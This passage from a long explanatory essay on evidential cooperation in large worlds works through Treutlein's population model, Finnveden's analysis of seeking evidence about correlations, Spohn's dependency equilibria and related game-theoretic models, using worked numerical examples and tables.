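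She also needs a common scale to compare EDT's 8.8 lives with CDT's one. Finding such a scale is notoriously difficult for people who are uncertain between moral theories, because a theory that adds up welfare and a theory that forbids certain acts may have no unit in common. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare. EDT and CDT use different probabilities but place the same value on saving a life, so a saved life can count equally under both.

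MacAskill and colleagues answer the worry that this scale is biased towards EDT with a case in which it favours CDT. Nora can direct $10,000 to a good charity for certain, plus another $20,000 if the predictor expected her to take one box. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives to an organization that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. The stakes for CDT are $10,000 with or without the twin, but his presence reduces the stakes for EDT from $9,600 to $4,800.

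The evil twin makes the same choice as Nora but has opposite aims. Some strangers might instead share her aims but tend to make the opposite choice. If they were exactly as numerous as the strangers who tend to choose as she does, their effects would cancel and CDT would decide the matter. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. That doesn't cover someone who is sure that one group is larger but has no idea which, because the effects she expects can still cancel. Their better answer is that, unless Nora has some reason to think she is unusual, she should expect people in her position to tend to choose as she does.

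Some people will find the wager too powerful. If Nora's credence in EDT were one in a trillion, about eleven trillion strangers with the same one-point correlation would be enough to outweigh CDT, which is only about a thousandth of Bostrom's lowest figure. A causal theorist may conclude that something is wrong with multiplying credences by stakes, rather than that she should follow a theory she is practically certain is false.

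In an infinite universe, any credence in EDT above zero is enough. MacAskill and colleagues compare acts by their expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent. As the region grows, the stakes for EDT grow without limit, while the stakes for CDT stay the same. As with averaging over regions, the verdict depends on where people are. If the people saved by contrary strangers all moved closer to Nora than those saved by the other strangers, the method might favour taking both boxes, though nobody would be better or worse off. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that anyone who rejects such methods will probably have to accept that many infinite worlds can't be compared at all.

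Adding up tiny correlations also doesn't show how risky the result is. A correlation of one in a billion with a trillion strangers could mean that about a thousand of them reason exactly as Nora does and the rest decide independently, or that there is a one-in-a-billion chance that all of them reason as she does. The expected number of extra cooperators is a thousand either way, but in the second case she will almost certainly give something up and get nothing in return.

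A cautious altruist might refuse such a gamble. Hayden Wilkinson, in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that on plausible empirical assumptions EDT leaves no room for this sort of caution in moral decisions. The reason is easy to see when the agents' luck is independent. Suppose Nora can save one life for certain or take an even chance of saving three, and a million perfectly correlated agents face the same choice, each with a separate coin. They save a million people in total if she plays safe and 1.5 million, give or take a few thousand, if she gambles, so even a very cautious altruist should gamble. But pooling doesn't reduce Nora's risk if she doubts whether anyone correlates with her at all, because that doubt applies to all million agents at once.

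### What the other Noras give up

In the medicine case, every stranger who makes the same choice as Nora saves lives, and she is glad of that wherever it happens. In ECL, by contrast, if she serves Tomas's values instead of her own, her choice is evidence that agents with other values will help her, but also, as with Finnveden's paperclip-lovers, that agents who share her values will make the same sacrifice.

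Treutlein built a model that accounts for both effects. It has *n* agents in separate universes, and each agent has a type, which combines her values, situation and options. He assumes that utility is additively separable and that beliefs and behaviour depend only on types, so no agent treats any particular universe as special.

Let *p*(*t*′|*t*) be the probability, according to an agent of type *t*, that any other given agent is of type *t*′. Let *u*(*t*′, *t*; *α*) be the value that an agent of type *t*′ provides to type *t* when everyone follows a plan *α*. An agent of type *t* then has the expected utility

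EU(*t*; *α*) = *u*(*t*, *t*; *α*) + (*n* − 1) Σ *p*(*t*′|*t*) · *u*(*t*′, *t*; *α*),

where the sum runs over every type, including *t* itself. The term before the sum is what she achieves in her own universe.

Now let *α* be the default, in which all agents pursue their own values, and let *β* be a compromise. Type *t* does at least as well under *β* if EU(*t*; *β*) is no lower than EU(*t*; *α*). Moving everything that agents of type *t* do to the right-hand side gives

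(*n* − 1) Σ *p*(*t*′|*t*) · [*u*(*t*′, *t*; *β*) − *u*(*t*′, *t*; *α*)] ≥ [1 + (*n* − 1) *p*(*t*|*t*)] · [*u*(*t*, *t*; *α*) − *u*(*t*, *t*; *β*)],

where the sum now covers only the other types. Dividing both sides by *n* − 1 leaves a term of 1/(*n* − 1) on the right, which is negligible in a large population. What remains is

Σ *p*(*t*′|*t*) · [*u*(*t*′, *t*; *β*) − *u*(*t*′, *t*; *α*)] ≥ *p*(*t*|*t*) · [*u*(*t*, *t*; *α*) − *u*(*t*, *t*; *β*)].

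The left side is what type *t* gains because other types compromise, and the right side is what it loses because its own members do. (The summary of Treutlein's paper prints the left side with the opposite sign. This looks like a slip, because the sentences around it describe the condition given here.)

The size of the population cancels out, because a larger universe proportionally increases both the number of agents who might help Nora and the number of agents like her who would be giving something up.

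The model's probabilities describe which types exist, but Treutlein argues that they can also account for uncertainty about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate. Nora can therefore weight each group by how strongly it correlates with her. Suppose a billion agents share her values and another billion share a different set. An agent who cooperates loses 1 unit by her own standards and gives the other side 3.

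| Correlation with same-value agents | Correlation with other-value agents | Expected loss | Expected gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 million | 3 million | +2 million |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 million | 3 million | −7 million |

The table leaves out the one unit that Nora gives up. If she counted only the agents who might help her, she would weigh 3 million units against that one and cooperate in both cases. In the lower row, cooperating would be a serious mistake, with an expected loss of 7 million, even though the agents with other values are just as likely to follow her as in the upper row. If both populations were a thousand times larger, the expected loss would be 7 billion.

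When the two groups are equally large, Nora gains by cooperating only if her correlation with same-value agents is less than *b*/*c* times (here, three times) her correlation with the others. Finnveden's condition for a deal between paperclip-lovers and staple-lovers combines the two sides' versions of this requirement. Nora wanted to correlate with people who shared her aim in the election, but in ECL those correlations count against cooperating.

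The wager also depends on which row applies. If Nora gives EDT 1% credence, she has a strong reason to cooperate in the upper row, because 1% of 2 million is far more than the single unit at stake under CDT. In the lower row, EDT and CDT both recommend pursuing her own values, so she has nothing to hedge. A large world can therefore make EDT's recommendation more important without making it favour cooperation.

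### Giving a little

Agents in the table either cooperate fully or not at all. In practice, agents can usually give a small share of their resources, and the first bit of help for a neglected aim tends to achieve the most.

Treutlein studies two types who divide their resources between their own values and each other's, with diminishing returns. A symmetrical version is easy to work out. Suppose each agent has one unit of resources, and the value produced is the square root of the amount spent. Let *p* be the weight Nora gives to agents of the other type and 1 − *p* the weight she gives to her own. If every agent spends a share *s* on the other type's values, she expects

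(1 − *p*)√(1 − *s*) + *p*√*s*

from each agent on average, compared with 1 − *p* if nobody compromises. The best share is *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), and it improves on the default by a proportion of √(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))²) − 1.

| Weight on own type : weight on other type | Best share to give | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 3 : 1 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10 : 1 | 1% | 0.5% |

The gain is roughly proportional to the square of *p*, because as *p* gets smaller, agents give less to the other side and what they receive in return also counts for less. Treutlein credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". If returns are logarithmic instead, as in Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia" model, the gains shrink more slowly, because a tiny share of resources spent on a neglected aim achieves a lot.

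So a tenfold difference in correlation doesn't have to rule out cooperation. With square-root returns, Nora would still give away about 1% of her resources, though this is far from the even-handed compromise that Oesterheld derived for perfectly correlated agents.

### Who correlates with whom

Whether ECL matters in practice depends heavily on how much more strongly agents correlate with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni, whose model of decision-making makes a large difference plausible, doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide those of advanced superintelligences either.

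Buhler gives a more detailed argument about humans, though he wrote it in 2023 and warns that it may not reflect his current views. He accepts that people should practise ECL in theory, but objects that accepting the same decision theory isn't enough to link two agents' decisions. The agents must also process evidence in similar ways and have received compatible evidence. He thinks human reasoning is so messy that a change of mood, or hearing the same fact from a different person, could break the link.

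He then asks who could meet such demanding conditions. Suppose a woman who has just had lunch plays one prisoner's dilemma against herself before lunch and another against a randomly chosen acausal reasoner in the universe. She is surely more likely to be linked to her earlier self. Buhler compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features. He concludes that most linked agents are linked because they share an origin, such as similar genes or experiences, which also shapes what they value.

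Buhler doubts the reply that some linked agents must have different values and that Nora can serve them by serving whatever is common among acausal reasoners in general. An agent with different values could have become linked to her in only a very few ways, and he sees no reason why such agents should be typical. To predict their values, Nora would need simulations accurate enough to track tiny accidents in their histories, and the resources these require might well outweigh what she could gain from cooperating.

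Buhler's point about fragile links supports his conclusion less than his point about shared origins does. If a change of mood can break the link between a person and her earlier self, it weakens her correlation both with agents who share her values and with everyone else. If both correlations weaken by the same factor, the comparison in Treutlein's condition doesn't change. The point about shared origins, by contrast, concerns the ratio between the two correlations.

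Oesterheld's reply that correct reasoning about decisions is compatible with almost any values has some force here. Plenty of agents may want less suffering without reasoning at all like Nora, and their correlation with her could be as weak as anyone's. But near-copies share her values and almost always choose as she does, which raises her average correlation with same-value agents. In the example with a billion agents on each side, suppose that Nora correlates perfectly with her near-copies and at 0.001 with everybody else. If only about one in five hundred same-value agents is a near-copy, her average correlation with that group is 0.003, the point at which cooperating stops being worthwhile. If about 0.9% are near-copies, the average is 0.01. Unless she can rule out proportions like these, she can't dismiss the lower row of the table.

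A better reply is that one act can serve many values. Suppose there are ten other value systems, each with a billion adherents who correlate with Nora at 0.001, while her correlation with same-value agents is 0.01. If each cooperator can help only one of the other ten groups, Nora's group receives about 3 million units and loses 10 million, so the variety of values doesn't help her. But if a single act provides 3 units to every other group, her group receives 30 million, well above its loss. This supports the part of Oesterheld's advice about widely shared aims, such as encouraging ordinary cooperation, over helping one particular kind of distant agent.

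Buhler concedes in a footnote that if the number of linked agents is enormous or infinite, the gains might be large even if hardly any of them have different values. This is true of the absolute size of any gain, since half a percent of a vast total, as in the square-root model, is still vast. But a larger population can't turn a loss into a gain. It also can't make a small percentage gain worth a great deal of effort, because any time Nora spends thinking about ECL is evidence that agents who share her values are spending time on it too.

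### Whether to find out more

If so much depends on the correlations, Nora might try to learn what they are before deciding. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks when an EDT agent should give something up to get this information. He assumes that agents can't observe or predict one another's choices, so they are linked only by the possibility that they reason alike.

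When two agents are in the same position, the answer agrees with common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and each can press a button that reveals whether the correlation between them is 0.5 or 0.1. Paying gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 if the correlation is 0.5, and loses $0.70 if it is 0.1. If both values are equally likely, paying without pressing the button loses $0.10 on average. Pressing it and paying only when the correlation is 0.5 gains $0.25 on average, before subtracting the price of the button, so they should press it if it costs less than $0.25.

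In a large population, an agent deciding whether to do research has to count the correlated agents who would also do it, just as when deciding whether to cooperate. In the example with a billion agents on each side, suppose Nora thinks her correlation with same-value agents is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.01. Cooperating without investigating would lose 2.5 million units on average. If everyone who investigates finds the true correlation and cooperates only when it is 0.001, she expects a gain of 1 million units. But her investigating is also evidence that, on average, 5.5 million agents who share her values are investigating, so it is worthwhile only if each of them gives up less than about 0.18 units to do it.

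The results are stranger when influence, in Finnveden's non-causal sense, runs in only one direction. He imagines a circle in which Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol, and Carol has 0.5 on Alice, with no influence in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

Alice should send money to Carol, who can influence her. Doing so is evidence that Bob, whom Alice can influence, also pays the person who can influence him, and that person is Alice. She expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Sending money to Bob would instead be evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, whom he can influence, which wouldn't benefit Alice. An EDT agent should therefore help those who think they can influence her, as long as the chain of influence eventually leads back to her.

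The same goes for what she should investigate. Suppose each influence of 0.5 reflects an even chance that the influence is complete or absent, and a button costing 10 cents reveals which. If Alice finds out whether she can influence Bob and pays only if she can, her expected payment falls from $1 to 50 cents. But her policy is evidence that Bob pays only if he can influence Carol, so her expected receipts fall from $1.50 to 75 cents. After paying for the button, she gains 15 cents, less than if she had not looked. If she instead finds out whether Carol can influence her, and pays only if Carol can, her expected payment also falls to 50 cents. Her expected receipts stay at $1.50, because Bob's version of this policy is to pay Alice only if she can influence him, and if she can't, her choice would not affect what he does anyway. She gains 90 cents after paying for the button.

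Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and still finds it puzzling. It implies that Nora should research which distant agents would regard their own decisions as evidence about hers, rather than which distant agents her decision is evidence about. Finnveden's procedure for finding a joint policy already required her to estimate how much influence other agents think they have.

Some evidence is harmful, however. If Alice takes her own choice as given when she works out how much influence Carol has on her, she will always get zero, because nothing Carol does can change the probability of something already certain. If all three reasoned like this, none would pay and all would lose. Finnveden argues that evidence is safe as long as it isn't Alice's choice or an effect of that choice. Such evidence may show that an influence estimated at 0.5 is really 1 or 0, but the estimate will still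 be 0.5 on average, so considering the evidence doesn't systematically destroy anyone's reason to cooperate.

An EDT agent who can design her successor has another reason to be careful, because the successor may not correlate with the same agents as she does. Suppose Alice and Bob each deploy a program, and each program can pay $1 to send $10 to the other side. Alice can choose a program that always defects, or one that would cooperate because it expects similar programs to do the same. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob deploys the cooperative kind, so her cooperative program would expect to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 by cooperating. But if Alice believes that her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or his program will do, she expects its cooperation to cost her $1 and bring her nothing, so she deploys the program that always defects. Finnveden expects that, in general,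 an EDT agent would want her successor to help the agents who correlated with her when she designed it, and to keep learning who they were.

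## Equilibria for agents whose choices are correlated

So far, Nora has decided whether to cooperate by estimating how other agents' choices vary with hers. The others are making similar estimates, so a compromise makes sense only if each agent does best by following it, given her beliefs about the others. Game theorists call a pattern of choices that meets a condition like this an equilibrium. The two best-known versions of the condition leave out what a change in one agent's choice would indicate about the others' choices, so neither can describe ECL.

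### What the usual concepts leave out

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only her own choice. Players may randomize, but they do so independently, so one player's act carries no information about another's.

For agents in separate universes with additively separable utilities, this means that what the others contribute to Nora's total utility stays the same whatever she does, so she can compare her acts only by their results in her own universe. Treutlein proves that in every Nash equilibrium of his population model, each agent does whatever best serves her own values in her own universe, however similar the agents are and however much everyone would gain from a compromise.

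The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a more flexible concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws an outcome at random, using probabilities that all the players know, and privately tells each player which action to take. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey.

Correlation of this sort can leave both players better off. Wolfgang Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) discusses a version of chicken in which two players each yield or stand firm. They get 6 each if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, she gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose that half the time the mediator tells both to yield, and otherwise tells one, chosen by a coin toss, to yield and the other to stand firm. A player who hears "yield" knows there is a two-thirds chance that the other heard it too, so she expects 4⅔ whether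 she obeys or not. A player who hears "stand firm" knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by obeying. Each averages 5.25, compared with 4⅔ in the Nash equilibrium where both randomize independently.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can't help the players cooperate. Suppose that half the time she tells both players to cooperate, and the other half she tells both to defect. When Nora hears "cooperate" in the dollar game, she knows that her partner heard it too, so she can get $5 by disobeying instead of $3 by obeying. Nora treats the instruction as evidence about what her partner will do, but she doesn't treat her own disobedience as evidence. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium, just as it is the only Nash equilibrium.

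### Spohn's alternative

Spohn thought of another kind of equilibrium around 1983, but put it aside because it seemed "of doubtful sense". He later changed his mind and named it dependency equilibrium. It is a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts in which each act with positive probability is best for its agent, conditional on being chosen.

The formulas show how little separates this from Aumann's concept. Let *p*(*b*|*a*) be the probability that the other players do *b* given that Nora does *a*, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be her resulting payoff. For every act *a* that has positive probability, and every alternative *a*′, the two concepts require

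correlated equilibrium: Σ *p*(*b*|*a*) · *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b*|*a*) · *u*(*a*′, *b*)

dependency equilibrium: Σ *p*(*b*|*a*) · *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b*|*a*′) · *u*(*a*′, *b*),

where the sums run over everything the others might do. As Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point out in a longer paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, the only difference is a single prime. In a correlated equilibrium, Nora imagines doing *a*′ but keeps the beliefs about others that go with *a*. In a dependency equilibrium, she uses the beliefs that go with *a*′, as an evidential theorist would.

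The probabilities describe what the agents believe, not a process by which they choose at random. Treutlein notes that if agents in different universes did choose at random, their choices would be independent unless some randomizing device were correlated across universes.

In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players assign probability 3/8 to both cooperating, 3/8 to both defecting, and 1/8 to each of the two mixed outcomes. If one player, Nora, cooperates, her partner cooperates with probability 3/4, so she expects 1.5. If she defects, her partner cooperates with probability 1/4, and she again expects 1.5. Since the two acts have the same expected payoff, both can have positive probability, and this is a dependency equilibrium.

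The correlation here is 3/4 − 1/4, or one half, which is also the threshold from the cost-benefit rule, because cooperating in this game lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Spohn found a family of such equilibria, one for every probability of cooperating between 0 and 1, and the correlation is one half whenever both acts have positive probability. In equilibrium the worse act can't have positive probability, and defecting would be worse if the correlation were any higher, while cooperating would be worse if it were any lower.

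For the same reason, an even chance that both players cooperate or both defect is not a dependency equilibrium, even though their choices match perfectly. Defecting has positive probability, but a player who defects expects a payoff of 1, compared with 2 for a player who cooperates.

### Acts that nobody expects

If everyone is certain to cooperate, Nora can't condition on defecting. An EDT agent who is certain of her own choice has the same problem. Spohn deals with it by treating certainty as a limit. A distribution is a dependency equilibrium if it is the limit of a sequence of distributions that each give every act positive probability, and if every act with positive probability in the limit is at least as good, in the limit, as every alternative.

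In the dollar game, suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − 1/*r* and both defect with probability 1/*r*. However large *r* is, a player who cooperates gets $3 and one who defects gets $1. As *r* grows, the probability that both cooperate approaches 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

Other sequences approach the same limit but make defecting the better choice. If each player defects with probability 1/*r* independently of the other, a player who defects will almost certainly meet a cooperator and get $5. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. Cooperation therefore depends on a belief about what defecting would indicate, even though both players are certain that neither will defect.

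Spohn and colleagues give an equivalent definition that makes this easier to see and doesn't use limits. Each player has a main belief and a series of backup beliefs, each used only if something happens that the earlier beliefs ruled out. In the dollar game, the main belief could be that both players cooperate, and the backup belief could be that both defect.

### Two types of agent

Treutlein extended the concept to large groups whose members are uncertain about one another's values and options. His example has two types, and each agent thinks any other agent is equally likely to be of either type. An agent who cooperates produces 2 units for her own type and 2 for the other. An agent who defects produces 3 for her own type and nothing for the other. Treutlein considers only patterns in which agents of the same type act alike.

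In any Nash equilibrium, everyone defects. Two agents can't do better in a dependency equilibrium, even if their choices are certain to match. If both cooperate, Nora expects 4 units, 2 from herself and 2 from the other agent. If both defect, she expects 4.5, because she produces 3 herself and the other agent has an even chance of sharing her type and producing another 3. Mutual cooperation is worse for her on average because it gains her 1 unit if their types differ but loses her 2 if their types are the same.

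With *n* agents whose choices all match, Nora expects 2*n* units if everyone cooperates. If everyone defects, she expects 3 from herself and 1.5 from each of the others, which comes to 1.5*n* + 1.5.

| Number of agents | All cooperate | All defect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 11 | 22 | 18 |

Three agents are indifferent, and with four or more, cooperating is strictly better. (Treutlein gives the figures in the last row for "10 players", but they fit an agent who has ten others around her. For ten agents in total, they would be 20 and 16.5.)

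The number of agents matters here because Nora is certain of her own type. She is sure to lose a unit at home, and with only one other agent, that loss outweighs her expected gain. In a large population the loss makes little difference, so the condition for a worthwhile compromise in Treutlein's population model doesn't depend on the population's size.

In this example, if agents of the same type always make the same choice, cooperating is worthwhile only if the correlation across types is at least ½ + 1/(*n* − 1). This minimum is 1 for three agents and 0.6 for eleven, and it approaches one half as the population grows, so cooperating is never worthwhile if the correlation across types is below one half.

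### Almost any improvement is an equilibrium

Folk theorems show that players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome in equilibrium if it is good enough for all of them, by punishing anyone who departs from it. Spohn proved a similar result for dependency equilibria in two-player games that are played once, and Treutlein extended it to many players and types. If an outcome assigns a definite act to every agent, and every agent likes it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium.

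The proof constructs beliefs that support the outcome.

1. Suppose the players are nearly certain that everyone will do their part in the outcome, but leave a small probability that everyone will follow the Nash equilibrium instead.
2. If Nora does her part, she remains nearly certain that the others are doing theirs, and expects roughly what the outcome gives her.
3. If she does anything else, the outcome can't be what is happening, so she concludes that the others are following the Nash equilibrium.
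4. By the definition of a Nash equilibrium, nothing she does against those choices can earn her more than the Nash equilibrium gives her, and she likes the outcome at least as much as that.
5. She therefore has no reason to depart from the outcome, and this remains true as the small probability shrinks to zero.

Some acts may have zero probability in the Nash equilibrium as well. Treutlein handles these by adding an even smaller probability that one player tries such an act while the others follow the Nash equilibrium.

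This resembles the threat in a repeated game, but nobody here detects or punishes a defection. If Nora departed from the outcome, that would only be evidence that everyone else had too. The theorem gives a causal theorist no reason to change her mind, because the definition of a dependency equilibrium already assumes that agents should compare acts as EDT does.

For ECL, the theorem implies that any compromise that leaves every type at least as well off as serving only its own values is a dependency equilibrium. However, the theorem covers only definite acts. In Spohn's game, for example, an even chance of joint cooperation or joint defection gives each player 1.5 on average, more than the 1 from the Nash equilibrium, but it isn't a dependency equilibrium. Distant agents might share their resources in any proportion, so Treutlein also extended dependency equilibria to a continuous range of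 acts, where each way of dividing resources is a separate act.

The theorem relies on the most favourable beliefs possible, in which one agent's defection would mean that everyone had abandoned the compromise. At the other extreme, Treutlein also proved that if every distribution in the sequence treats the agents' choices as independent, the sequence can only converge to a Nash equilibrium. When Nora's act gives her no evidence about anyone else's, the expected value of an act conditional on her choosing it equals its ordinary expected value. She then serves only her own values, even if she and everyone else accept EDT.

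When both agents are certain to cooperate, their choices are technically independent, because an event with probability 1 is independent of every other event. The dependence appears only in the sequence that leads to this limit, so the analysis has to consider the sequence as well as the limit.

### What the concept leaves undecided

Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including the one in which all agents serve only themselves. Proving that a compromise is a dependency equilibrium therefore shows only that agents with the right beliefs could choose it, and gives no reason to expect that they will.

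Some dependency equilibria are clearly bad. Spohn and colleagues describe a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if their choices differ. If each believes that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, she expects a payoff of zero from either act. Neither act is better, so this too is a dependency equilibrium. The only general lower bound is that each player expects at least the most she could guarantee herself, which is zero in this game.

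Other equilibria favor one player. In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, suppose that Nora and her partner assign a probability of one third each to both cooperating, both defecting, and only Nora cooperating. Nora then expects a payoff of 1, the same as from mutual defection, while her partner expects 2, the same as from mutual cooperation. Yet neither can do better, given her own beliefs.

The same freedom appears in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Spohn and colleagues consider a version in which the proposer can split $4 equally or keep $3. The equal split is a dependency equilibrium if the players think the responder would accept it but would probably reject the unequal one. Spohn and colleagues see this as a virtue of the concept, because people in experiments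 often propose roughly fair divisions. But they acknowledge that in a fuller version with many possible divisions, every division would be a dependency equilibrium.

For a typical game, the Nash equilibria are isolated points, but according to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), the dependency equilibria lie on a surface with many dimensions.

Spohn and colleagues note that rational players would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they also had to reject any equilibrium when another was better for everyone. This requirement is an additional principle, and the agents would still have to choose between compromises when several would benefit everyone.

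### Whose beliefs they are

A dependency equilibrium is a single probability distribution that all the agents share, so they also agree on what it implies about acts that nobody performs. Spohn and colleagues prove that if agents share a distribution, know that they share it, and know that the others also maximize conditional expected utility, the distribution must be a dependency equilibrium. They concede that the result is trivial, but say that the corresponding justification of Nash equilibrium is no deeper, and that a public announcement can easily create the knowledge that their result requires.

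Nobody can make a public announcement to several universes. Even if Nora and Tomas expect the same acts, they may disagree about what an unexpected act would be evidence of. If both believe that everyone will cooperate, but only Nora thinks that her own defection would be evidence that others defect, she cooperates and he defects. Treutlein calls the assumption of a common belief too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation produces it, and adopts it only as a starting point.

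Spohn and colleagues also model players who adjust their beliefs step by step as they deliberate. If a player's beliefs converge, they converge to a dependency equilibrium, but only in that player's mind. Two players who start from different beliefs may reach different equilibria.

Spohn argues that the correlation in a dependency equilibrium may have a common cause, in reply to the worry that such equilibria make no causal sense because Nora's choice seems to depend on her partner's and her partner's on hers. For example, the criminals in the original prisoner's dilemma story have a long history together, so their beliefs and desires may be entangled before the police separate them.

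This explanation doesn't extend to agents in separate universes, who share no history. Treutlein attributes their correlation to their similar decision procedures and situations, which might count as a logical dependency or as an abstract kind of common cause. Spohn and colleagues hope their causal explanation will also satisfy causal theorists, but it isn't clear that it should. In the smoking case, a common cause links smoking to cancer, but a causal theorist still smokes. She can likewise accept that a shared past explains why the prisoners tend to choose alike, but deny that this is a reason to cooperate.

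### Related models

Several economists and computer scientists have proposed other models in which a player expects the other players to act differently if she does. The models differ in why she expects this and in whether it counts as good reasoning.

| Model | What a player expects if she changes her act | Verdict on the dollar game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | The others act as before | Both defect |
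| Correlated equilibrium | The others still obey the mediator | Both defect |
| Dependency equilibrium | The others' acts vary as the shared beliefs imply | Both may cooperate, both may defect, or their acts may be uncertain |
| Kantian equilibrium | Everyone makes the same change | Both cooperate |
| Evidential equilibrium | The others' acts vary as her own projections imply | Depends on the projections |
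| Magical thinking | The others' acts vary with hers, more for some players than for others | Depends on the player |
| Translucent players | The others may notice and respond | Both may cooperate or both may defect |

The economist John Roemer developed the Kantian equilibrium, in which players judge an act by what would happen if everyone did the same. In the dollar game, each player compares $3 with $1 and cooperates. Spohn and colleagues describe this as a morally motivated change to the players' decision rule, because Roemer's players want to do the right thing and work out what that is largely from what others do. An evidential theorist stops cooperating once she thinks the others' choices are uncorrelated with hers, but someone who cooperates because it is right may continue.

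In a symmetric game, the act that is best for everyone to choose is also a dependency equilibrium, because players can believe that whichever act one of them chooses, the others will choose it too. Spohn and colleagues therefore treat Kantian equilibrium as a special case of their own concept. Kantian equilibrium works only in games that are at least roughly symmetric, although Roemer suggests ways to loosen this restriction. For example, if Nora can build a society that Tomas values and Tomas can relieve suffering that Nora cares about, the question "what if everyone did likewise?" has no obvious meaning.

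*Evidential Equilibria* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2015) defines the concept most similar to dependency equilibrium. Each player has a "social projection function", which gives her probability for each act of each other player, given her own choice. The players are in a consistent evidential equilibrium if each makes the best choice according to her function, and her predictions given that choice are correct. If a player's choice makes no difference to her predictions, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and both players defect in the dollar game. If each player predicts that the other will make the same choice as she does, both cooperate.

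For two players, Spohn and colleagues regard this as the same as dependency equilibrium, apart from a technicality about randomized acts. With three or more players, the two concepts differ. Suppose Nora expects both of her sisters to choose as she does. Her sisters' choices should then be correlated with each other too, but a projection function treats the other players as independent of one another. So three or more players can't all know one another's functions and agree with them, unless the functions are constant. Under additive separability, the difference doesn't affect what Nora expects to gain, because she can add up each agent's expected contribution separately, but it does affect whether the agents can share one set of beliefs.

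Al-Nowaihi and Dhami consider this reasoning a heuristic or bias that people use when they are uncertain about others, whereas Spohn and colleagues defend it as fully rational.

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, are more critical still. According to Spohn and colleagues, they treat such thinking as a cognitive error in which a player believes that her choice influences her opponent to make the same one. They aim to describe behaviour rather than recommend it. They state axioms about how a group of players behaves in various prisoner's dilemmas, and prove that these hold exactly when the players act as if their expectations about their opponents varied with their own choices. In an earlier version, *Foundations for Cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013), each player has a parameter for how strongly she thinks this way, which an observer can work out from her choices.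 The parameter can differ between players, so some can cooperate while others defect in the same game.

Spohn and colleagues object to the label. A player who expects her partner to choose as she does need not believe that she influences him, just as someone who sees one calculator's display need not believe that it controls the other's. But Daley and Sadowski's model describes what players do, and a player who wrongly believes that she influences her partner may choose exactly as an evidential decision theorist would.

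The remaining model involves real influence. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops the usual assumption that players are "opaque" to one another. Nora may believe that if she switched from cooperating to defecting, her partner would switch too. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) suggests that her partner might sense her guilt, and shows that translucency can explain many regularities in how people play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

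Halpern and Pass also require each player to believe that the others would still be rational if she switched, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. According to Spohn and colleagues, the resulting equilibrium roughly requires that each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself. In the dollar game, each player can guarantee herself $1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify, but an outcome in which only one player cooperates doesn't.

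A causal theorist can accept this argument for cooperating when the players are face to face, because one player's visible change of mind can affect what the other does. So the argument doesn't help Nora and Tomas, who can't see anything about each other.

Spohn and colleagues suggest that much of the experimental evidence for these rival models could equally support dependency equilibrium. This support is weak because the concept is consistent with so many patterns of behaviour. A more demanding test would be to ask players what they expect others to do after each choice they could make, then check whether their answers predict what they choose.

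## Choosing one compromise for everyone

Since so many compromises can be dependency equilibria, Nora and Tomas can't tell from that condition alone which one to carry out. They also can't talk it over, so each has to pick one and hope the other picks the same one.

### Many deals that suit both sides

Treutlein illustrates the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who each care about what both of them do. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can divide their units between Alice's values and Bob's. Every unit spent on Alice's values adds 1 to her utility. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns. If Alice spends *a* on them and Bob spends *b*, Bob's utility is √(2*a*) + √(2*b*).

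If both serve only their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. This is wasteful, because the last unit Bob spends on himself does him little good, while the first unit from Alice would do him a lot. Whatever total they spend on Bob, he does best if each of them provides half of it.

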